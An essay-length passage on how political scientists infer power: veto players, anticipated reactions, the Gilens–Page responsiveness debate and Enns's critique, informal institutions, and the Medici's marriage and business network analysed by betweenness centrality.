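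Simply counting veto players can exaggerate how hard it is to change a policy. Tsebelis (2000), in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, shows that a veto player adds no constraint if its preferences lie among those of the others. He calls this absorption. In an invented example, spending on a programme is at 0 on a scale, and each veto player accepts any change that brings spending closer to the level it wants. A party that wants 2 will accept anything up to 4, because 4 is as far above 2 as 0 is below it. A party that wants 8 will accept anything up to 16. Giving a veto to a third party that wants 5 changes nothing, because it will accept anything up to 10 and the party that wants 2 already rules out everything above 4.

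Absorption, where a veto makes little difference because its holder agrees with the other decision-makers, can end suddenly. The French president could refuse to sign ordinances, which the government issues itself, but could not veto laws passed by parliament. Refusing to sign mattered little as an option while the president and the parliamentary majority were on the same side. When President François Mitterrand, a Socialist, faced a right-wing majority, he refused to sign its ordinances, and the majority had to pass the same measures through parliament as laws. Mitterrand had held this formal power all along, but a researcher who had studied only the earlier years would have had little reason to think it important.

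Tsebelis also describes cases where a proposal needs more support than the rules suggest. In the French Fourth Republic, at the height of the cold war, governments often announced they would not count Communist votes in their favour, so they had to find a majority without them. The European Parliament needed an absolute majority of its members to propose certain amendments. If a third of members were absent, that meant three quarters of those present, and amendments that most members present wanted sometimes failed.

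Some good evidence supports the theory. In sixteen European countries, Tsebelis found fewer significant labour laws where the veto players were further apart ideologically. He also points to the Single European Act of 1987, which brought qualified majority voting into use in the Council. Hundreds of new laws followed, and the Community completed its single market within five years. This example is less convincing because the governments gave up their vetoes to build a single market, so they presumably wanted those laws to pass.

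David Mayhew found in 1991 that the United States passed about as many significant laws when different parties controlled the presidency and Congress as when one party controlled both, which seemed to count against the theory. Tsebelis answers that ending a filibuster takes sixty of the hundred senators, so even a party that controls both the presidency and Congress usually needs some of its opponents' votes. His explanation is plausible, but he already knew the result when he gave it.

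### When nobody casts a veto

Researchers cannot reliably find veto players by looking for vetoes, as another invented example shows. The current policy is at 0, the proposer wants 10, and a veto player wants 2. The veto player can accept or reject the proposal but cannot amend it.

The veto player would reject anything above 4, because that would leave it further from its ideal of 2 than it is now. The proposer knows this and offers 4, which leaves the veto player exactly as far from its ideal as before. We can assume that the veto player accepts (or that the proposer offers slightly less than 4 to make sure). Without the veto player, the policy would have moved to 10, so the veto player has changed the result by 6 without casting a veto.

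An anticipated reaction occurs when a proposer asks for less than it wants only because it expects a veto player to refuse. Carl Friedrich, the political scientist who introduced the idea in the 1930s, warned that this kind of influence is easy to miss. The public record would contain only a proposal that passed, so by the method Dahl used in New Haven, the proposer would get all the credit and the veto player none.

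The veto player has avoided a policy of 10, but it is no better off than when it started. It would have done better by making the offer itself. It could have proposed 2, and the other side would have accepted because 2 is closer to 10 than 0 is. Tsebelis thinks the advantage of making the offer usually belongs to Congress in presidential systems and to the government in parliamentary ones, which is the opposite of what the systems' names suggest. An American president can draw a lot of attention to a plan, but Congress writes the bill that the president must sign or veto. Bill Clinton's administration sent Congress a detailed healthcare plan in 1993, but congressional committees considered so many conflicting changes to it that its supporters gave up.

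Suppose instead that the proposer had wanted 4 from the start. It would have proposed 4 and the veto player would have accepted, but the veto player would have made no difference to the outcome. The record would be the same in both cases, so no one could tell them apart by studying the vote.

An early draft or a private letter might reveal what the proposer really wanted. The other way to find out is to see what happens when the veto player's wishes change:

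| What the veto player wants | Proposal if the proposer wants 10 | Proposal if the proposer wants 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 10 | 4 |

We can tell the two proposers apart only when the veto player becomes more permissive. If someone stricter takes over the veto and wants 1, both proposers retreat to 2, and we still cannot distinguish them. The best evidence that someone was holding others back may therefore come after they have stopped, which is why Gaventa looked for moments when the coal company's hold on its Appalachian valley weakened.

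In this example, a veto would happen only if the proposer misjudged what the veto player would accept. Charles de Gaulle misjudged French voters in 1969, when they rejected his proposal in a referendum he had called. Politicians also sometimes provoke a veto so they can blame their opponents for it. A long list of vetoes may therefore mean that people are bad at predicting one another or are quarrelling for an audience. The list may also leave out a veto player because everyone knows what that player would reject and is afraid to propose it.

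### Did Congress control the Federal Trade Commission?

Barry Weingast and Mark Moran faced this problem when they studied the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American agency that enforces consumer protection and competition law. Many people thought such agencies had escaped Congress's control. The usual evidence, they noted in *The Myth of Runaway Bureaucracy* (1982), was that Congress rarely held hearings on what the agencies did, gave little attention to their budgets and appointments, and often knew little about their work.

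But Congress would also have had little reason to hold hearings if the agencies were already doing what it wanted. Members could wait for constituents to complain, and an agency that needed members' support would try to avoid complaints. We should therefore expect hearings to be rare whether Congress has no control over an agency or complete control.

In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control* (1983), Weingast and Moran tested whether Congress controlled the FTC or the agency acted independently. If Congress was in control, the agency should have changed what it did when the members who oversaw it were replaced by members with different views, whereas an independent agency should have carried on as before. Weingast and Moran measured members' views by the scores that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gave politicians for their votes, and checked whether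 the kinds of cases the FTC took up changed along with the scores. They found substantial evidence that Congress systematically influenced the agency's decisions. According to Wikisum's *Weingast and Moran*, a set of graduate students' reading notes, the main influence came from congressional subcommittees.

This suggested a new explanation for why many in Congress were attacking the FTC by the end of the 1970s. The agency had become much more active during the decade, and its critics said it had gone too far. Weingast and Moran argued that the FTC had been doing what its overseers wanted, until nearly all the members who controlled the relevant Senate subcommittee left between 1976 and 1979. Their successors wanted a less active agency. On this account, Congress had been getting its way during the quiet years, and the public fight began because it had changed its mind, not because it had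 finally noticed a runaway agency.

Timothy Muris, who had run the FTC's consumer protection bureau, disagreed with them about how much control Congress had in *Regulatory Policymaking at the Federal Trade Commission* (1986). They replied the same year in *Congress and Regulatory Agency Choice*. Terry Moe, another political scientist, made a broader attack in 1987. According to Wikisum's notes on *Moe*, he argued that theories of congressional dominance assumed Congress was in control and then described how it might exercise that control, which showed that control was possible but gave no reason to expect it. Moe also criticised the evidence from the FTC and thought the theory paid too little attention to other institutions that influence agencies.

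His last point is especially hard to answer because the FTC's leadership was changing as well as Congress. Presidents choose the FTC's chairmen, and in 1977 Jimmy Carter appointed Michael Pertschuk, a former senior aide to the Senate Commerce Committee. Pertschuk may have pursued the cases that senators liked because he wanted to please them, or because he had always agreed with them. Even if he was following his convictions, the senators had influenced the agency if they helped him get the job, but if Carter picked him for other reasons, the influence was Carter's.

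Congress's inaction is even harder to interpret when there are several veto players, meaning actors who must all agree before a policy can change. Suppose that, on a numerical scale of possible policies, the House wants 3, the Senate wants 7, and the FTC chooses 5. The House would block any move upwards and the Senate any move downwards, so the FTC's choice survives although neither chamber likes it. Any other choice between 3 and 7 would also have survived. Tsebelis expects agencies and courts to have more freedom when veto players disagree, so Congress leaving a decision alone is weak evidence that it approves.

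I still think the 1983 study is better evidence than a count of hearings, because the FTC's caseload could have stayed the same when its overseers changed.

### The army as a veto player in Turkey

Tsebelis counts institutions and parties, which every democracy has. He says some countries may have other veto players, "possibly army officials" among them, but leaves them out of his basic analysis. Leaving out the army would have been a serious mistake in Turkey in the 1990s.

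The Turkish armed forces overthrew elected governments in 1960 and 1980, and in 1971 they forced a prime minister out with a written ultimatum. The 1982 constitution gave their commanders seats on a National Security Council, alongside the president, the prime minister and three other ministers. On paper, the council could only advise. The cabinet had to consider its recommendations as a priority but did not have to adopt them.

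Necmettin Erbakan, the leader of an Islamist party, became prime minister in 1996 in coalition with Tansu Çiller's centre-right party. At a council meeting on 28 February 1997, the commanders pressed him to accept measures to protect the secular state, including eight years of continuous compulsory schooling, which would close the middle-school sections of religious schools. Erbakan signed a few days later but was slow to carry the measures out, and the commanders kept up the pressure. He resigned in June, hoping to hand the premiership to Çiller as the coalition partners had agreed. But President Süleyman Demirel asked Mesut Yılmaz, an opposition leader, to form a government, and parliament passed the schooling law in August.

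Turks call these events the "postmodern coup", but none of the steps looks like a military veto in the formal record. A council gave advice, a prime minister resigned, a president chose a new prime minister and parliament passed a law.

We can be more confident about the army's influence here than in the example with the policy of 4. The commanders had stated their demands before the government acted, everyone knew that Erbakan's party opposed the change to religious schools, and earlier coups had made the threat of another believable. But business associations, trade unions and much of the press also wanted Erbakan gone, so the generals might not have succeeded alone.

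Ten years later the army tried again and failed. In April 2007, while parliament was choosing a president, the general staff posted a statement on its website warning that it would defend secularism. The governing party's candidate, Abdullah Gül, had once belonged to Erbakan's party. The government publicly rebuked the generals. When the Constitutional Court annulled the first round of voting, the government called an early election and won it with about 47 per cent of the vote. Parliament elected Gül that August.

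Reforms earlier in the decade had weakened the National Security Council, but nobody could tell from the reforms whether the generals would still get their way. The government found out by defying them. If it had withdrawn Gül's candidacy, observers would probably have concluded that the army's veto was as strong as ever, even if the generals had been bluffing.

The idea of an unwritten veto player is easy to abuse. A researcher who adds the army to the list whenever a reform fails, and removes it whenever one succeeds, can explain any outcome after the fact without being able to predict it. To avoid this, the researcher has to say in advance which matters the army cares about, what it wants and how it could punish a government that refused. The Turkish army's record on secularism met that standard in 1997, but it would not justify counting the army as a veto player on unrelated matters such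 as the price of bread.

### Do investors have a veto?

Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business has a privileged position in every market economy. Governments need investment and jobs, because they tend to lose elections in a recession. But private companies decide how much to invest and whom to employ, and a government cannot normally order them to do more, so it has to offer conditions that make them want to. Officials therefore look after the interests of business without waiting for lobbyists to ask.

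He developed the point in *The Market as Prison* (1982). If a reform makes investment less profitable, companies invest less, unemployment rises and the government suffers. Nobody has to organise this or intend it as a punishment, because each company is just looking after its own money. Politicians who foresee the result may drop the reform before anyone has proposed it, which is one way to produce what Bachrach and Baratz called a nondecision.

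Investors can block a government's policy without a formal vote, but we mostly see this when a government misjudges how they will react. In September 2022 the British government of Liz Truss announced about £45 billion of tax cuts without explaining how it would pay for them. Investors sold government bonds, borrowing costs jumped, and the Bank of England had to step in to stop a crisis at pension funds. Within a month, a new finance minister had cancelled most of the tax cuts and Truss had announced her resignation. A more cautious government would have left the tax cuts out of its budget, and nobody would have seen that investors had blocked them.

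It isn't clear that this was power, if power means the ability to secure outcomes an actor favours. The people who sold bonds wanted to avoid losses, and many may have liked the tax cuts. Lindblom's argument works best if we count unintended effects as power, as Lukes does when the actor could have foreseen them. If we don't, investors still limit what governments can do, much as an oil shortage might, but treating them as a single actor with its own wishes is misleading.

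Another objection is that business often loses. David Vogel showed in *Fluctuating Fortunes* (1989) that American companies suffered a run of defeats from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, as Congress passed major laws on pollution, consumer protection and workplace safety. He found that they did better when the public was worried about the economy. This counts against the claim that business always has a veto, but it fits Lindblom's mechanism quite well. Politicians who expect growth to continue have less reason to fear losing office over a new regulation.

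Adam Przeworski and Michael Wallerstein questioned the economics of Lindblom's argument in 1988. In their model, a government can tax the profits that shareholders spend on themselves while sparing the profits they reinvest. Once such a tax is in place, companies have no reason to invest less, so the government can redistribute a great deal without the damage that Lindblom predicted. But investment falls if companies see the tax coming, so even in this model, plans to redistribute can do economic damage, at least during the transition.

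Companies also have good reason to exaggerate. A firm that says a rule will drive it abroad may be bluffing, and a minister who drops the rule will never find out. The minister may also drop it because voters care more about jobs than about the rule. In that case the voters got what they wanted, but the record would look the same as if the company had frightened the government into it.

Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson tried to address this problem in a 2002 study of how the American welfare state began. They reasoned that a company's threat to leave works better against a single state than against the country, because it can move from Ohio to Indiana far more easily than it can leave the United States. Business should therefore have lost influence when the federal government took over much of social policy during the Depression. They argued that this happened, and that the Social Security Act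 of 1935 went well beyond what most employers wanted.

Some employers had supported the Act, and other scholars had taken this as a sign that business was behind it. Hacker and Pierson thought these employers could no longer prevent such a law, so they backed the version they disliked least. A researcher who looked only at their public position in 1935 would have wrongly concluded that they got what they wanted. To avoid that mistake, we need to know what people wanted before they adjusted to what they could get.

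## Can influence be read from whose wishes become policy?

Hacker and Pierson had to work out what employers had wanted before the politics of 1935 forced them to compromise. Opinion polls provide this kind of evidence for the general public, because pollsters often ask about a proposal before the government decides on it. A researcher can collect hundreds of these questions, compare how people on high, middle and low incomes answered, and look up which proposals became policy. If policy follows one group's answers more closely than another's, that group may have more influence.

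The method doesn't depend on anyone's reputation, and it includes proposals that never reached a vote, as long as a pollster asked about them. Its results somewhat resemble Dahl's formula, since they describe how the chance that a policy is adopted rises or falls with a group's support for it. But these are correlations, and Dahl wanted to know what the group's support had caused.

### What Gilens and Page did

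The best-known study of this kind is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page. Gilens and his assistants had gathered 1,923 questions from national surveys conducted between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favoured or opposed a specific change in American federal policy. The study kept 1,779 of them, leaving out those about constitutional amendments or Supreme Court rulings, those without answers broken down by income, and those where it was unclear whether the policy had changed.

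Different surveys used different income brackets, so Gilens estimated how people at the tenth, fiftieth and ninetieth percentiles of income would have answered each question. The fiftieth percentile represented the average citizen and the ninetieth represented the economic elite. This was a broad definition of "elite", because a household at the ninetieth percentile had an income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. Gilens and Page defended it with a 2011 survey in which the views of the top 2 per cent of earners correlated much more strongly with those of the top 10 per cent (0.91) than with those of the average respondent (0.69).

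For interest groups, they took the lobbies that *Fortune* magazine had listed as the most powerful and added ten industries that spent heavily on lobbying. They scored each proposal by the groups on either side:

alignment = ln(F + 1) − ln(O + 1)

F is the number of groups strongly in favour plus half the number somewhat in favour, and O is the same count for groups opposed. Because of the logarithms, each extra group on a side changes the score less than the one before. A second strong supporter adds 0.41 to the score, while an eleventh adds only 0.09.

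Finally, they checked whether the government had made the change within four years, and ran a regression:

P(change) = a + b₁ × average citizens + b₂ × affluent citizens + b₃ × interest groups

Each coefficient b estimates how the chance of a policy change varies with one group's wishes when the other two groups' wishes stay the same. The table compares these estimates with those Gilens and Page found when they included only one group's wishes in each regression.

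| Whose wishes | Coefficient alone | Variation explained alone | Coefficient with all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 3.1% | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 4.9% | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 2.8% | 0.56 |

In Gilens and Page's analysis, average citizens seem to influence policy when their preferences are considered alone, but their estimated effect falls almost to zero once the preferences of the affluent are included. With the other groups neutral, a proposal had about an 18 per cent chance of becoming policy if one in five affluent people favoured it and a 45 per cent chance if four in five did. The chance stayed at around 30 per cent however many average citizens favoured it. Gilens and Page concluded that average citizens had "little or no independent influence".

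Interest groups did not make up for this, because their positions were almost unrelated to what average citizens wanted. A single business group had about as much influence as a single mass-membership group, such as a union, but business groups had a larger combined effect, mainly because about twice as many of them took part in each dispute.

The three variables together explained only 7.4 per cent of the variation in whether policies changed. A real influence can be small compared with everything else that affects a law, so this doesn't refute the study. But it makes it hard to justify the word "oligarchy", which journalists used and Gilens and Page did not. Even when the affluent and the interest groups both strongly favoured a proposal, it succeeded only about 56 per cent of the time.

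### Powerful or lucky?

Average and affluent citizens often want the same policies, so average citizens may get what they want even if the government listens only to the affluent. Gilens and Page, who called this "democracy by coincidence", did not claim that average citizens usually lose.

The philosopher Brian Barry had drawn a similar distinction in *Is It Better to Be Powerful or Lucky?* (1980). He defined success as a person's chance of getting the outcome they want, and split it into two parts. Luck is the chance of getting it without trying, and decisiveness is how much trying adds to that chance. Someone whose success is all luck can therefore get what they want nearly all the time without having any power.

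In an invented country, the government always does what the affluent want:

| Proposal | Affluent | Middle | Result | Result if the middle had wanted the opposite | Result if the affluent had wanted the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a new port | For | For | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Pay for flu vaccines | For | For | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Raise the petrol tax | Against | Against | Fails | Fails | Passes |
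| Shorten school holidays | Against | Against | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Cut inheritance tax | For | Against | Passes | Passes | Fails |

The middle gets its way on four of the five proposals, but only by luck, since nothing it did would have changed any result. A researcher sees only the first four columns of the table. A government that listened only to the middle would have produced the same record on the first four proposals. This is the problem of observational equivalence again. Only the inheritance tax distinguishes the two governments, and even there the finance minister might have acted for her own reasons.

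Barry's formula, if we apply it literally, counts the affluent in this country as merely lucky too, because they get everything they want without trying. To see that they have power, we have to consider what would have happened if they had wanted something else, which the last column shows. Dahl made the same change when he redefined power as the effect of an actor's preferences. Keith Dowding calls it "systematic luck" when groups regularly get what they want because of how society is arranged. The term fits Lindblom's investors quite well, at least if governments would look after the economy whatever investors wanted.

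### When the middle and the affluent disagree

In *When do the Rich Win?* (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien searched the same 1,779 questions for ones like the inheritance tax. They identified what a majority of each income group wanted on each question.

| | Most affluent people against | Most affluent people in favour |
|---|---|---|
| Most middle-income people against | 616 | 107 |
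| Most middle-income people in favour | 78 | 978 |

The two majorities agreed on 1,594 proposals, or 89.6 per cent. On the other 185, the affluent won 98 times and the middle 87. Omar Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, had also found that the middle won 47 per cent of these cases. When Branham and his colleagues kept only the 101 disagreements where support differed by at least ten percentage points, the affluent won 56 and the middle 45.

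Gilens and Page wrote that when most citizens disagree with economic elites, "they generally lose". These counts contradict that claim, at least for elites as they measured them, but they don't show that the two groups had equal influence. Most proposals fail, and the middle more often opposed the change. If the government had ignored everyone and rejected all 185 proposals, the middle would have won 107 of them, or 58 per cent, compared with the 47 per cent it actually won.

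The passage rates are more informative. The government adopted 37 per cent of the proposals with majority support only among the affluent and 26 per cent of those with majority support only among people on middle incomes. This difference is at the edge of statistical significance. People on low incomes did worse. Proposals that they and the middle favoured but the affluent opposed passed 20 per cent of the time, slightly less often than proposals that no group's majority wanted.

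The 185 cases also provide less evidence than 185 independent ones would. Bashir found that at least nine are questions about NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, so a single agreement counts as at least nine victories for the affluent. And the policies the affluent won were not always ones people expect them to want. Most of them favoured access to the abortion pill RU-486, for example, while most middle-income people opposed it.

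### Can statistics separate groups that agree?

The regression uses more of the data than these counts do, because it compares how strongly each group favoured a proposal even when most people in both groups were on the same side. But support among middle-income people and support among affluent people were correlated at 0.94, so there were few proposals that one group favoured much more than the other.

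Gilens and Page thought part of this correlation came from errors that both groups shared. A slanted question, for instance, might push everyone's answers in the same direction. They estimated these errors by comparing 116 sets of similar questions, and their correction reduced the correlation to 0.78. They considered the regression's results implausible without this correction. Their coefficient of 0.03 therefore depends on their estimate of errors that nobody can observe directly.

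Bashir tested their method on simulated data in which average citizens had influence, with a coefficient of 0.41. In more than 20 per cent of his trials, the method still estimated that influence as close to zero. He concluded that it was too unreliable to support such a strong claim.

Gilens replied that the simulation was at fault. Correlated variables make estimates less precise but do not bias them, and the standard errors already account for the lost precision. Bashir had set the coefficient at 0.41, but converting the simulated outcomes to yes or no reduced it to 0.30. He had also kept only about 5 per cent of his simulated datasets, those that most resembled the real one in certain respects, and their average estimate was 0.11. When Gilens removed both steps, fewer than 1 per cent of the trials gave a result near zero.

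I think Gilens made the stronger case, although his simulation also dropped the yes-or-no outcomes found in the real data. But both men built their simulations around the corrected correlation of 0.78, so neither tested whether the correction was right.

Peter Enns raised a different objection in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015). Even when the middle and the affluent support a proposal to different degrees, the proposals the middle likes best are usually the ones the affluent like best. Policy therefore ends up about where it would if the government followed the middle and ignored the affluent. Gilens and Page could answer that this is still democracy by coincidence, but they would then need evidence that the middle, rather than the affluent, gets the policies it wants by coincidence.

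### How Simpson's paradox can hide influence

In his earlier work, Gilens had avoided the overlap by looking only at proposals where support differed between income groups by more than ten percentage points. On the 723 proposals that divided the poor from the affluent in this way, the coefficient was 0.02 for the poor and 0.46 for the affluent. Many researchers copied this approach because it seemed obvious.

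Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation of Research on Policy Responsiveness*, argues that it creates a statistical illusion called Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each part of the data disappears when the parts are combined. These invented figures show how it can happen:

| Who likes the proposals more | Support among the poor | Share that pass |
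|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 20% | 40% |
| The affluent | 40% | 50% |
| The poor | 60% | 35% |
| The poor | 80% | 45% |

In each pair of rows, proposals with more support among the poor pass more often. But the best straight line through all four rows is flat, so a researcher who combined them would conclude that the poor had no influence. The line is flat because proposals that the affluent like more pass more often, and those proposals have less support among the poor.

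Enns simulated a world in which the poor and the affluent had equal influence, with a coefficient of 0.164 each. On this simulated data, Gilens's method gave coefficients of −0.01 for the poor and 0.49 for the affluent, almost exactly what it had given on the real data. When Enns added a variable to the real data marking which group liked each proposal more, the coefficients became 0.33 for the poor and 0.31 for the affluent.

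Enns warns that this doesn't prove the poor have as much influence as the affluent. When he simulated a world in which only the affluent mattered, a corrected method still gave the poor a coefficient of 0.31, so it can find influence that doesn't exist. The old method can err too, by missing real influence. He concludes that preferences in this dataset are too similar to show which income group the government follows.

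Researchers can still use the data to separate the influence of the public as a whole from that of interest groups, since the two often want different things. In Enns's regression, public opinion and business groups both predicted policy, and the difference between their effects was not statistically significant.

On his blog, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2026) asked Enns whether the article changed the political conclusion, since proposals are still more likely to pass when the affluent like them more than the poor do. Enns doubted that this gives the affluent an advantage. In 1986, 17 per cent of the affluent and 6 per cent of the poor supported a $700 million cut in Medicare, the health insurance programme for older Americans. The affluent liked the cut more than the poor did, but most of them opposed it, so a better chance of its passing would hardly have helped them.

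That example works only for unpopular proposals. If a proposal that most affluent people want is more likely to pass than one equally popular with the poor, the affluent do benefit. But they may benefit only because politicians, large companies or billionaires happen to want similar things, which in Barry's terms would make the affluent lucky.

The biggest gap in this research is the lack of data on what billionaires want. Enns notes that two teachers in Bakersfield, California, could together earn enough to reach the ninetieth income percentile. Gilens and Page suspected that much of the influence they had found belonged to a far richer group, but they had no data on what its members wanted. Nothing in this dispute excludes the possibility that a few hundred people rule, because a national survey would hardly ever reach one of them.

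### Evidence from Europe and from campaign money

European researchers have repeated the American work in countries where private money matters less in elections. Wouter Schakel examined nearly 300 proposals in the Netherlands between 1979 and 2012 and found that policy followed the wishes of people with high incomes much more closely than those of anyone else. Ruben Mathisen found unequal influence in Norway, as did Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer in Germany. If these results are right, campaign donations cannot fully explain unequal influence.

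But Enns lists Schakel and Mathisen among those who followed Gilens's approach, so their results may contain the same illusion. He also criticises several comparative studies that use the gap between two groups' support as a variable. If A is support among the affluent and M is support in the middle, a regression on the gap alone estimates

b × (A − M) = bA − bM

The two groups get effects of equal size in opposite directions, whatever the data contain. Adding M as a second variable removes this restriction, but the result is just the original regression in another form, with the same problem of overlapping preferences.

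Some comparative work uses not only polls but also data on how much each class gains or loses from taxes and benefits. It finds that fiscal policy has mostly served the economic interests of the middle class, and that this has changed little as market incomes have become more unequal. This may be because the middle class has power over policy, or because policy happens to favor it for other reasons.

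Lax, Phillips and Zelizer (2019), in *The Party or the Purse?*, examined how individual US senators voted in 49 Senate votes from 2001 to 2015 and concluded that earlier work had overstated the influence of the affluent. They found that when senators had to choose between their party and the affluent, party mattered more. A Republican senator may vote as the affluent wish because the Republicans who elected him want the same thing.

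The most promising approach is to find something that changes one group's influence without changing what anyone wants. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025) used the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling, which allowed companies and unions to spend without limit on independent political campaigning. The share of campaign contributions from the top 1 per cent of donors then tripled. Over the same period, legislators' votes moved closer to the preferences of the wealthy. This shift was especially clear in votes on taxes and spending, and among legislators who relied most on the largest donors.

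Many other things changed after 2010, so the timing alone proves little. Babenko and her colleagues also looked at what happened when donors died. A death cuts off money for reasons unrelated to how a legislator was going to vote, so if the votes then change, the money was probably having an effect. They call this evidence "plausibly causal", which seems fair. But a death also ends the donor's contact with the legislator, so some of the effect may have come from access or friendship. That matters less for measuring power, since the donor had influence either way.

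### What the polls leave out

All these studies of public opinion depend on what pollsters chose to ask. Gilens and Page's list of proposals was broader than the agenda in Washington, so it included some that politicians refused to consider. But they could not tell those apart from proposals that politicians considered and rejected. Pollsters also rarely ask about tax breaks for one or two companies, where an interest group may face no opposition.

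A reader of Gelman's blog suggested how this could hide the power of the very rich. If a proposal reaches the agenda only when at least some of them support it, pollsters would ask mainly about matters on which the rich disagree, and many of them would appear to lose. Proposals that all of them opposed would be missing from the data, much as clean air was missing from the agenda in Gary.

Polls also record what people want without showing how they came to want it. Gilens and Page acknowledged that interest groups and politicians try hard to shape public opinion, and that their success might help explain why average and affluent citizens agree so often. If so, some of the 1,594 proposals on which the two majorities agreed may reflect Lukes's third dimension of power. Branham and his colleagues had good reason to set those proposals aside, since they cannot show who wins a disagreement. But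 if a company had talked the public out of wanting a regulation, that proposal would be counted among the agreements.

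## How can someone rule without holding office?

When a handful of people decide everything in private, opinion polls are little help in finding out who governs. Ministers and generals may obey one of these people even though he holds a minor post, or none, and they could legally ignore him.

Such arrangements can be described as informal institutions, which *Informal Institutions and Comparative Politics* (Helmke and Levitsky, 2003) defines as "socially shared rules, usually unwritten", that people create, communicate and enforce outside official channels. For much of the twentieth century, for example, politicians in Mexico's ruling party let the president choose the party's candidates, a practice they called the *dedazo*, the pointing of a finger.

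A habit counts as an informal institution only if people expect some penalty for breaking it. Diners take off their coats in a warm restaurant because they are hot, but a man who keeps his hat on in church can expect disapproval. Ministers who visit a retired president every week may simply enjoy his company, but if they would expect to lose their jobs for staying away, their visits are evidence of an informal institution.

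Informal rules can support the official ones or defeat them. Helmke and Levitsky sort informal rules by whether the official rules work and whether people want the results those official rules would produce.

| | Official rules work | Official rules are weak |
|---|---|---|
| **People want what the official rules would produce** | Complementary: customs of courtesy and specialisation help the US Senate do its business | Substitutive: Peruvian peasants organised their own patrols after the army left their area during an insurgency |
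| **People want something else** | Accommodating: Chilean presidents in the 1990s shared power with their coalition partners, although the constitution let them do much more alone | Competing: civil servants in Ghana expected to lose standing at home if they put office rules before favours for relatives |

In Chile, unwritten rules left presidents with less power than the constitution gave them. Elsewhere, such rules can give someone who holds no office more power than any official, even if every official fully obeys the constitution.

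When politicians act in ways a constitution doesn't explain, they may be following no rule at all, so it would be a mistake to always assume a hidden one. Helmke and Levitsky want researchers to establish what people expect, whom the rule binds and how it is enforced. Helmke had done this for Argentina's Supreme Court. The constitution protected the judges' jobs, but they expected each new government to pack the court with its own people, and this expectation explained their behaviour better than the constitution did.

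### A banker who was hardly ever in office

The Republic of Florence had elaborate rules to stop any one family from taking over. As Naked Capitalism's *The Medici's Quiet Coup* (2024) recounts, the city filled its offices by a mixture of election and lottery, and terms were short, only two months for the Priors, who made up the governing council. Yet the banker Cosimo de' Medici dominated the city from 1434 until his death in 1464, and his family ruled it for most of the next three centuries.

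*Robust Action and the Rise of the Medici, 1400-1434* (Padgett and Ansell, 1993) lists the offices Cosimo held. He was Gonfalonier of Justice, the head of the government, for three two-month terms. He also spent a year as one of the city's bank officials and served on a few commissions.

Florentine clerks recorded speeches at the city's advisory meetings almost word for word, but Cosimo hardly ever gave one, so he left little record there either. People who came to his house to beg for a decision usually got little more than "Yes my son, I shall look into that". Requests kept arriving, other people guessed what he wanted, and the results tended to suit him. Padgett and Ansell call this style "robust action", because a man who never commits himself to a goal keeps his options open while his opponents use theirs up.

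A researcher who traced decisions through the official record would have had trouble finding Cosimo de' Medici. Asking well-informed people who held power, as Hunter did in Atlanta, would have worked much better. Foreign princes knew to go to Cosimo's private palace to settle international business, and the city's officials complained that they had been left out.

### Turning marriages into data

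Padgett and Ansell wanted to know how the Medici had got into this position. They started by coding the ties mentioned in Dale Kent's history *The Rise of the Medici* (1978), which describes the alliances of the period family by family. They counted everyone with the same surname as one family, typically about nine households.

The study counted a family as elite if it had several members who spoke regularly in the advisory meetings or qualified for high office, or if it was one of the old noble clans that the city had barred from power. Of the 215 families that met this definition, 92 had a marriage or business tie recorded in Kent's book, and these made up the network.

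Padgett and Ansell coded nine kinds of tie:

- **Kinship:** marriage.
- **Business:** trade, partnership, employment in a bank, and shared or rented property.
- **Politics:** patronage and personal loans.
- **Friendship:** personal friendship, and putting up money to guarantee an exile's good behaviour.

For each marriage, they noted which family supplied the bride. Fathers arranged these matches partly to form political alliances, and a family that gave a daughter with a dowry was claiming the higher status of the two.

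They first tested the usual explanations for who had joined which side. The median wealth of families in the two parties was almost identical, at 20,874 florins for the Medici side and 21,053 for the oligarchs, and the neighbourhoods they came from did not differ significantly. People at the time saw the Medici as champions of newly risen families against an old and wealthy oligarchy. The Medici did have more supporters from new families, but they also had many from old ones. A study like Mills's, which compares people's backgrounds, would have found that both parties came from the same elite.

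The two sides differed much more in how they were connected. The leading oligarch families had intermarried extensively, while the Medici's supporters had few ties to one another or to anyone else in the elite. The Medici married into old families from other parts of the city and did business with newer families in their own quarter, but they almost never did both with the same family. Only 14 per cent of their marriages were within the quarter, compared with 59 per cent of their business ties. The old families looked down on the new ones and seldom met them, so the two groups were unlikely to combine against their leader.

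Padgett and Ansell could predict most families' loyalties from these ties. Among the families that depended on the Medici for their connections to the rest of the elite, 93 per cent joined the Medici party.

### What betweenness measures

Network researchers have a measure for this kind of position, called betweenness centrality. It describes how often someone lies on the shortest route between two other people:

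betweenness of a person = (sum, over every pair of other people, of the share of shortest routes between them that go through that person) ÷ (number of such pairs)

In an invented network of five people, Anna, Bruno and Carla all know one another. Carla also knows Dario, and Dario knows Elena. To find Carla's betweenness, we look at the six pairs among the other four people. Anna and Bruno know each other, and so do Dario and Elena, so neither pair needs her to connect them. The other four pairs (Anna and Dario, Anna and Elena, Bruno and Dario, Bruno and Elena) can reach each other only through Carla. Her betweenness is therefore 4/6, or 0.67.

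| Person | Number of ties | Betweenness | Betweenness if Anna meets Elena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Bruno | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Carla | 3 | 0.67 | 0.25 |
| Dario | 2 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Elena | 1 | 0 | 0.08 |

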